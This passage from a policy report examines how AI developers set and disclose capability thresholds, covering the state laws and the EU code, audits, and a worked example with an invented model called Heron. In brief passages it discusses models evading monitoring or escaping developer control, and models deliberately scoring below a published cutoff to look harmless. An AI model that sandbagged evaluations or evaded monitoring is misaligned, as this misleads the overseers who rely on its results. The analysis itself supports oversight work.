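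They propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. This resembles the elicitation evaluators already do for dangerous capabilities, and it has the same weakness, which is that the auditors can't be sure they have tried hard enough.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make models more likely to act against human intentions. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore make models misbehave more often even while it slowed their progress.

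### Would a capability index work better?

Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would have caught the jump from GPT-4o to o3, and they are closer to the dangers people worry about. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work within the companies and verify the figures.

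But companies would first need a common index. The scores in the table come from a method that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the Epoch AI research organisation's public index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI would be unwise to accept a limit based on scores that only a competitor could calculate, and Anthropic could raise the same objection to a loss measured on OpenAI's code.

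A capability index is also open to gaming, because a developer near the limit would benefit from low test scores, whereas companies are usually tempted to inflate their benchmark results. The score also comes late, because a company can't measure the finished model's capability until the model exists and somebody could steal or misuse it. By contrast, it can measure loss and forecast the model's strength before it begins reinforcement learning.

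Using both measures would make evasion harder, since a company would have to hide progress at two stages of training. But it wouldn't show where to set the limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A capability score of 150 or 170 also doesn't correspond to a known number of expected deaths, so somebody would still have to judge how much risk each limit allowed.

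Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on loss, because even a temporary slowdown would give people more time to prepare. They would prefer to restrict research on better training methods as well. Otherwise companies would keep making discoveries they weren't allowed to use, and capabilities could jump when the limit ended or somebody broke it. They add that a reasonable third party should judge compliance, and note that Pachocki didn't name one. If each company judged for itself whether a new training method counted as gaming the limit, the company that most wanted to exceed the limit would determine how strict it was in practice.

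## What does the law require developers to disclose about their thresholds?

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest AI developers to describe their capability thresholds, but let them choose the thresholds themselves. The EU's regulator can object to weak thresholds, while officials in the three states mostly can't.

| | Who sets the threshold | What the developer publishes | What only officials receive | Who checks |
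|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Safety framework; summary of tests and results at release | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Attorney general, who can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same | A new state office; attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same | Independent auditor, every year from 2028; attorney general |
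| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developer, who must justify the choice | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and a report on each model | European Commission |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the act, each of these companies must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". A company therefore has to explain its thresholds, but they don't have to be strict or include a number.

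The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls expert-level help a relatively high standard.

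SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is only part of a risk threshold. It specifies how severe the harm must be, but for probability it requires only that the risk be "material", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The definition also only determines which risks a company must write about, so a company that found a material risk of catastrophe, described it accurately and followed its own framework could still release the model without breaking the law.

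When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. The act doesn't mention scores or test cutoffs, so a company could probably comply by reporting that it had tested for biological weapons and found the model below its threshold. It may also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Some cutoffs could qualify for redaction, since a detailed account of a weapons test might help someone build a weapon.

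The public learns much less about models that companies use only internally. A company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. OpenAI hadn't yet released Astra when it announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, so SB 53 didn't require the announcement. The release came 27 days later, so both events could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

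A company can also change its thresholds, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company raises a published biology cutoff on 1 March, and on 2 March releases a model that scored between the old cutoff and the new one. It has until 31 March to publish the change, so people could be using the model for four weeks before the change is public. If the cutoff was never in the framework, the company may not have to publish the change at all. Anthropic went further in its 2025 policy, promising to publish changes before they took effect.

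California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. SB 53 gives no official a specific power to test a model or demand the full results of a company's tests. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. An analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill took "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

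Employees may be the best check on a weak threshold. SB 53 protects staff working on catastrophic safety risks who tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. They can report a cutoff they think is recklessly high even if the company has followed its own framework. The attorney general may pass the report to the legislature or the federal government, but can't fine the company just for choosing that cutoff.

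### New York's missing prohibition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same companies as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way. It also refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles them. A court might decide that a framework without any measurable threshold isn't detailed enough, though the act doesn't define "in detail".

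The first version of New York's act went much further. It prohibited a company from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). That standard was vague, but it would have let a court decide that a company had accepted too much risk, even if the company's own framework allowed it. The legislature then replaced the whole article with the present text, which contains no such prohibition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirms that the governor signed the replacement as the final version.

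The final act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can write rules. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information if this would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use that power to make them publish their test cutoffs. Choosing the cutoffs for them would be harder to justify, because the office's rules must implement the act, which leaves that choice to the developers.

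Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, the act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same wording about thresholds as California's law but also requires an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 7 July 2026. Some duties begin in January 2027, and the audits a year later.

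To keep auditors independent, the act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. It can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

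The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials are also entitled to the report, but only with the permitted redactions. The auditor may therefore know a cutoff that neither the public nor the state sees.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

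Independent experts drafted the code. One of them was Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2024 proposal that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The code takes a similar approach. For each systemic risk, a developer divides the possible levels of danger into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, although estimates of risk can also play a part. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer then has to do four things:

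1. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.
2. Justify why deciding in this way keeps the risk acceptable.
3. Compare the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin.
4. Proceed only if it finds that all the systemic risks are acceptable.

The code doesn't define "acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide this themselves, but must do so in advance so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. That would have prevented some of what the companies' own policies allow, such as moving a warning threshold after a model has crossed it. But a developer can still revise its framework between models or choose a lenient standard from the start. METR has published a template with sample wording for the tiers and notes that the code doesn't require any of it.

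In the EU, unlike in the American states, the Commission can reject a developer's justification for its thresholds. Developers must by law assess and reduce systemic risk, and following their own frameworks may not be enough. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

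The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how strictly it will judge thresholds. To reject a threshold, the Commission would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and neither the act nor the code gives a figure. Officials may find it easier to fine a company for a missing document than for a threshold that experts disagree about.

### OpenAI's attempt to comply

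OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a developer publishes to satisfy these laws. It is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI prepared under the EU code. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks.

The code has already influenced which dangers OpenAI covers. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the new document includes "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to consider. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and publishes no tiers for it, which seems inconsistent with the code's call for measurable tiers.

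For the other three risks, OpenAI describes three tiers each. These are the upper two for weapons and cyberattacks:

| | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | "Meaningful" help for novices making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Substantial help for small organisations, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human help |

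Much of this wording comes from the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. It is no more precise here, although OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds". Astra already fits the wording of the top cyber tier in the published table, so OpenAI would seem to need a fourth tier to meet the code's requirement and to distinguish Astra from a more dangerous successor.

The definition of harm changed much more than the tiers did. The new document replaces the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage with the law's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The financial threshold is therefore at least a hundred times lower. A model might need less ability to help someone kill 60 people than to help them kill 6,000, so one would expect some capability thresholds to be lower too. The same descriptions might suit both levels of harm,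 but OpenAI doesn't explain why they would.

As in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI relies on a holistic judgement and on test cutoffs that it sets in advance but doesn't publish. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, it won't release the model without further safeguards. The framework doesn't define acceptable risk beyond naming factors such as the scale and probability of harm, and it doesn't assign particular safeguards to particular tiers.

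OpenAI's framework is more informative about inconclusive results. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. But it presents this as an example of past caution, so it isn't clear whether releasing another model with inconclusive results without extra safeguards would violate the framework.

OpenAI's use of two documents also affects what the law can enforce. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, but the promise to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards is in the other document, the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI couldn't safely claim to be keeping that promise while breaking it. But it could probably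 withdraw the promise without breaching the framework that California enforces.

The fuller version that OpenAI prepared for the EU may contain the missing cutoffs and definitions. If so, European officials can judge whether the thresholds are reasonable, while Californians have to rely on the summary.

### Outside auditors by New Year's Eve

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

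In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the January deadline also covers reviews by the companies' boards.

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. They can spend that month learning how each company works, but they won't yet know the minimum they are supposed to check for. The content of the standards will matter more than the hiring date. If the standards require only a procedure for deciding whether a model is dangerous, each auditor will be checking whether the company follows its own thresholds, as in Illinois. If they require a stated cutoff and a reason for it, the accord could require more than SB 53 does.

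The kind of auditor also matters, because checking a company's procedures takes different skills from judging its tests. Accounting firms have long experience of checking internal controls, and some are already interested. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), for example, offers advice to company directors on behalf of EY, which sells audits. Such a firm could confirm that the right executive signed a form, but it would need specialist help to judge whether testers had tried hard enough to draw out a model's hacking skills.

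No law obliges the companies to keep these commitments, though the White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord could affect Illinois, whose law allows a company to comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard if that standard includes independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's.

### What can an auditor find?

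Suppose a developer's framework includes a test of laboratory troubleshooting, with a cutoff of 80%. An auditor with full access could discover that:

- the company skipped the test for one model;
- it tested an earlier version that was weaker than the one it released;
- the model scored 82% and the company reported 78%;
- someone released the model before the responsible executive had approved it.

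These would all be serious failures that outsiders would be unlikely to discover. But the Illinois act doesn't require an auditor who thinks the cutoff should have been 50% to say so. The audit covers compliance with the act and the company's internal controls, and the act provides for recommendations only on how the company could comply better.

Two companies could release the same model and only one would be in breach, because they chose different cutoffs. Suppose one developer adopts the strict cutoff of 38.5 on the invented hacking test and another adopts 60. Each has a model that scores 55 and releases it without extra safeguards. The first has broken its framework and could be fined $1 million. The second has complied fully, and will stay compliant even though its cutoff clears half of all the dangerous models it tests.

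For example, xAI once published a limit under which a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. An auditor could truthfully have certified that such a model complied.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a compliance audit differs from a review of the evidence. Anthropic followed the procedure in its policy, so an auditor might well have been satisfied, even though METR found the evidence inadequate. A good auditor might still have noticed the missing survey answer, because the omission made Anthropic's published account inaccurate.

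An Illinois auditor might be able to challenge a weak threshold using the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is in the section auditors have to check. If a company claims that its cutoff keeps the public safe, and its own scientists have written that it doesn't, the auditor could report the claim as misleading. But the act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company can avoid the problem by making a weaker claim.

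Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A violation is easier to prove when a developer has published a cutoff of 38.5 than when it has promised to respond to "significant" capabilities, because it can dispute what "significant" means. The fines are small, but companies would still want to avoid a lawsuit, which would bring bad publicity and force them to hand over documents.

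### The case for trusting first

The best defence of these laws is that legislators don't know enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. It lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for others to check.

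Recent experience supports the argument against fixed numbers in law. A law based on Anthropic's saturated tests for the junior researcher threshold would have classified Opus 4.6 as dangerous, a conclusion Anthropic and METR both rejected. Companies also discover new dangers faster than legislatures pass amendments. Under SB 53, companies can add a threshold as soon as they see the need, and they must then follow it.

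Holding companies to the thresholds they choose has some value even if those thresholds are weak. Companies take a bigger risk if they quietly make exceptions, and publication lets critics compare companies. SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, and New York's office could add to what companies must publish without a new law.

But SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. Ziosi and colleagues support the law as a critical first step, but conclude that California needs to strengthen how it evaluates and assesses models and make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They think California has to make some choices early, including how detailed safety frameworks should be, since that will affect how the state manages these risks for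 years.

These are fairly friendly critics. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in it. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser is at OpenAI. Their experience makes the report better informed, but it is not the harshest case against SB 53.

A critic could accept that the science is immature and still object to letting companies set their own thresholds. Uncertainty about the right threshold is a reason to revise it often, and perhaps to leave a larger margin. It doesn't show that the company selling the model should choose the threshold, especially when regulators have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. The laws also produce less evidence than they could, because legislators can learn little about which thresholds work from a summary that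 leaves out the scores and thresholds.

California already accepted the risk of putting a number into law when SB 53 used 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. That number will also go out of date, because a company that learns to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power could avoid most of the act's duties for that model. The act therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition. The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model meets the definition. Nobody in the state government has a similar duty to review the thresholds companies use to decide whether a model is dangerous.

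## What should a published threshold decision contain?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois let a developer announce that a model is below a threshold without publishing the score or the cutoff, so readers can't check the decision. To check it, they need enough information to work through the decision again, replace any assumption they disagree with, and see whether the answer changes. The company should already have most of this information, because its executives need it to decide.

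### Ten things to publish

1. The exact version of the model, and who will be able to use it. A company might test a weaker version than the one it releases, and evidence that justifies access for a few vetted customers may not justify publishing the weights.
2. The cutoff, and the date the company fixed it. If that date is later than the first results, the company may have chosen the cutoff to suit them.
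3. Who chose the cutoff, and why. The reasons should include how likely the company thought danger was before testing, and how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm. Readers can then substitute their own figures.
4. The result, with its uncertainty. An average just below the cutoff is less reassuring if some of the runs were above it.
5. How the evaluators treated inconclusive evidence, such as refusals, crashed runs and saturated tests. A different rule can turn a pass into a fail.
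6. How hard the evaluators tried to draw out the ability. Readers need to know the staff, time and tools involved, and whether the score was still rising when the work stopped.
7. The assumptions that connect the test to the danger. A low score means little if they are wrong.
8. What the company would have decided at nearby cutoffs and under other reasonable assumptions. This shows which disagreements matter.
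9. Any dissent, with the reasons for it. People who saw all the evidence and still disagreed probably know where the case is weakest.
10. Who signed the decision, and who could edit the published account. Outsiders then know whom to question.

Some evaluators already publish parts of a threshold decision. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and its report showed that this opinion relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

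In September, METR (2026) listed its main evidence for Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten working days of access to run its own small set of tests. It also disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text.

A summary of staff opinions can easily leave out dissent. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing every answer, without names, would make such mistakes easier to find.

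### Declaring the assumptions

The seventh item is the hardest to write, because evaluators may not notice all the assumptions they make. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify the main ones. To infer from a failed test that a model is safe, a developer has to assume that:

- it has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm;
- a model that can't do the test tasks can't do the dangerous task either;
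- the testers drew out the model's full ability.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. For example, a company might test thoroughly whether a model can break into a computer network by exploiting software flaws, but a model that fails that test might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse. Experts can study how attackers work, and testers can have better access to the model than any attacker, such as a version without safety training. The assumptions are much harder to justify for a model that acts on its own, since it might find a method no human has considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

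Developers make further assumptions when they use today's tests to judge whether the next model will be dangerous. They look for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursors do come first, and early enough for the developer to notice them. Suppose a company tests after every fourfold increase in computing power, but the dangerous ability appears after only a twofold increase beyond the precursor. The model could then gain both abilities between one test and the next. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how large the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability will be, or whether there will be one.

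Barnett and Thiergart want the law to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to stop development if the experts find the justifications inadequate. They believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a strict version of this rule could stop much of frontier AI development. Many governments would reject that, but they could still require developers to publish their assumptions. A developer that has to write "we assume that attackers can't improve on our testing methods" may decide to leave a larger safety margin, and outsiders will know which assumptions to challenge.

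### The record for an invented model

Suppose a company tests its model, Heron, on 200 hacking tasks and scores it by the percentage it completes. As in the earlier hacking example, the company assumes that safe models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group.

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Heron 2.0, the version on sale; customers use it on the company's servers and can't download the weights |
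| Cutoff and date | 38.5%, averaged over five runs; fixed on 3 March, five weeks before the first run |
| Who chose it, and why | A safety committee of seven, which assumed a 10% chance of danger and considered a miss 90 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Result | Average of 35%; the five runs ranged from 33% to 37% |
| Inconclusive evidence | Heron refused six tasks (3%) in every run. The company counted them as successes, which raised the average to 38% |
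| Effort | Three engineers for four weeks; the average at the end of each week was 24%, 31%, 34% and 35% |
| Assumptions | The figure for safe models comes from 12 older models, and the figure for dangerous models from three that the company trained to hack. Engineers spent six weeks on each. A model that can't do these tasks can't attack a power grid |
| Nearby cutoffs | See the next table |
| Dissent | Two of the seven wanted more safeguards first, because they put the chance of danger before testing at 15% |
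| Signature | The chief executive, on 12 May; nobody else could edit the record |

A score of 38% has a likelihood ratio of about 0.09, just under the limit of 0.1. This puts the chance that Heron is dangerous at about 1.0%, below the committee's maximum of 1.1%, so the company releases the model without extra safeguards.

| Assumption | Cutoff | Decision at a score of 38% |
|---|---|---|
| As the committee decided | 38.5% | Release |
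| 5% chance of danger before testing | 42.2% | Release |
| 15% chance of danger before testing | 36.2% | Add safeguards first |
| A miss is 120 times as bad as a false alarm | 37.0% | Add safeguards first |
| Dangerous models average 55% | 32.1% | Add safeguards first |

The company could have announced only that Heron was below its cyber threshold, which would have been true. The record also shows how narrowly Heron passed, and that two committee members had a reasonable case for holding it back.

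It also reveals a mistake that the dissenters missed. The engineers spent six weeks on each of the models used to set the cutoff but only four on Heron, whose score was still rising. Two more weeks would have made the comparison fair, and a one-point gain would have put Heron over the cutoff. The company also based its figure for dangerous models on only three examples, which gives a standard error of almost six points, so the true average could easily be 55%.

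How the company counted refusals didn't affect the outcome, since Heron would have passed with either 35% or 38%. But the choice looks important, and readers could have argued about it for weeks if the company had published the rule without the numbers.

### A public list of developers' choices

A company that decides what goes in its own record can leave out choices it would rather not defend. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the EU's code of practice has this weakness, because it requires some justifications but lets developers decide how much to justify and what counts as adequate.

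OpenAI counted refusals as successes in some of its tests of Astra. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but points out that it was a decision about which error to prefer, and that OpenAI's system card didn't distinguish it from a technical decision. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment. With better science, researchers might measure the loss of monitoring more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide how much was acceptable.

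Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which developers have to make value judgements. It could follow the stages in the existing code, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and explain the principles behind it. The AI Office could compare companies and challenge one that repeatedly made unusual choices, but it wouldn't prescribe the decisions.

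If every company had to state how it counts refusals, readers could see whether one changed its rule when a model came close to the cutoff. A regulator's list of required disclosures would also make it harder for companies to leave out an awkward choice. But a long list could hide the few decisions that matter, as the refusals in Heron's record show. The AI Office should therefore ask developers how the result would have changed if they had chosen differently.

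People may also find it hard to agree on which choices involve values. The pathologists who counted tumours in the dioxin study would probably have called their decisions about borderline growths purely technical, and developers would say the same of some choices that belong on the list.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough recent attempt to check a company from inside took place at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They investigated whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Anthropic showed them training data, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It didn't pay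 METR but gave it free use of its models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the team. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

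One of the tests for Anthropic's automated research threshold is a doubling in the speed of progress. An estimated speedup of about 2 times, with 1.3 and 3 both plausible, is too uncertain to show whether the company has met that test. The result also depends on whether current progress is compared with its earlier speed or with what its speed would be now without AI. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than a doubling.

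In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

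The evaluators also saw what Anthropic had left out of its public account. Its public report in August put the speedup from AI at less than double. In the private version, Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Because the cutoff is two, that wording would have made the result sound inconclusive rather than like a pass.

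### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, which METR could share freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further.

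METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

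The table is still better than silent omission, because readers know which conclusions they can't check. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, noted that the company relied substantially on non-public evidence, but the review didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. An evaluator that has seen the evidence is well placed to judge this, and should publish its judgment for each important redaction.

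### Would developers train towards a published cutoff?

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, as critics did with xAI's limit on lying, and gives people who bear the risk some way to object. But publication also has drawbacks, and a company may have good reasons to keep some of the record secret.

Publishing the cutoff might lead a developer to train its model to score just below it. This concern is stronger when a regulator or an outside evaluator sets the cutoff, because a developer that sets its own cutoff knows the number whether or not anyone publishes it.

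In that case, the evaluator can publish the cutoff and keep the test questions secret. The evaluator could also run a second test that the developer has never seen. If Heron scored 38% on the familiar tasks and 55% on new ones of the same difficulty, the evaluator would have strong reason to suspect the first result.

A developer could also delay publication by giving its cutoff to an outside evaluator before testing begins and having the evaluator publish it with the decision. This would show that the developer hadn't moved the cutoff after seeing the results. But the published cutoff may end up in later models' training data, and a model could then deliberately score below it to look harmless. Evaluators would therefore have to keep replacing the tasks, even if the cutoff stayed the same.

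### Would the details help attackers?

Publishing some details would certainly help attackers. A biology test might reveal which step of making a weapon is hardest and how a model helps with it. A hacking test might include unfixed software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for such cases, and would withhold an assumption from the public if it could alert attackers to a new threat.

Partial disclosure avoids most of the risk that a published decision will help attackers. An attacker learns little from knowing that Heron scored 38% against a cutoff of 38.5%, or that two committee members disagreed. The description of the testers' effort needs more care, because a method for getting around a model's refusals would help anyone who wants to misuse the model. The company can publish how long the testers worked and how much the score rose, and show the method only to evaluators.

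Delaying publication of sensitive details works well for software flaws, which stop being dangerous once most users have installed a fix, but it works badly for biology, where a laboratory technique may stay useful for decades. Companies should share the biological details in confidence with experts who can judge them.

### Would the results help competitors?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions in METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material.

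Companies have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep training secrets private, since publishing them could help a careless rival build a dangerous model sooner. But a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Anthropic also had an unusually large commercial interest at the time, because it was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

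The objection is much stronger for METR's assessment than for most threshold decisions. METR was studying how quickly Anthropic improves its models, so its best evidence was about how Anthropic trains them. Heron's record contains no training information that a rival could copy. A company that tests for hacking or weapons skills can therefore publish much more than Anthropic allowed METR to.

Publishing evidence after a delay only partly solves the problem. Training methods lose their commercial value as rivals catch up, so Anthropic could release some of the evidence later. But if progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a year's delay covers about as much progress as two years once did. The company might have replaced the model several times before the public could check the decision.

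Confidential disclosure is more promising, and the British Parliament is now testing how far Anthropic will accept it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for the unredacted report in November. White (2026) refused for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify.

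Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but said Anthropic could still give it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is sound, because the committee doesn't compete with Anthropic. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, but it could reduce that risk by letting members read the report on its premises without taking copies, as Illinois will allow for auditors.

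Even when an evaluator has full confidential access, the public has to rely on that evaluator's account of the evidence. A second evaluator would help by studying the same material separately and publishing its own conclusion. If both concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, readers would have more reason to believe it, even without seeing the data.

### Do companies respond to what outsiders find?

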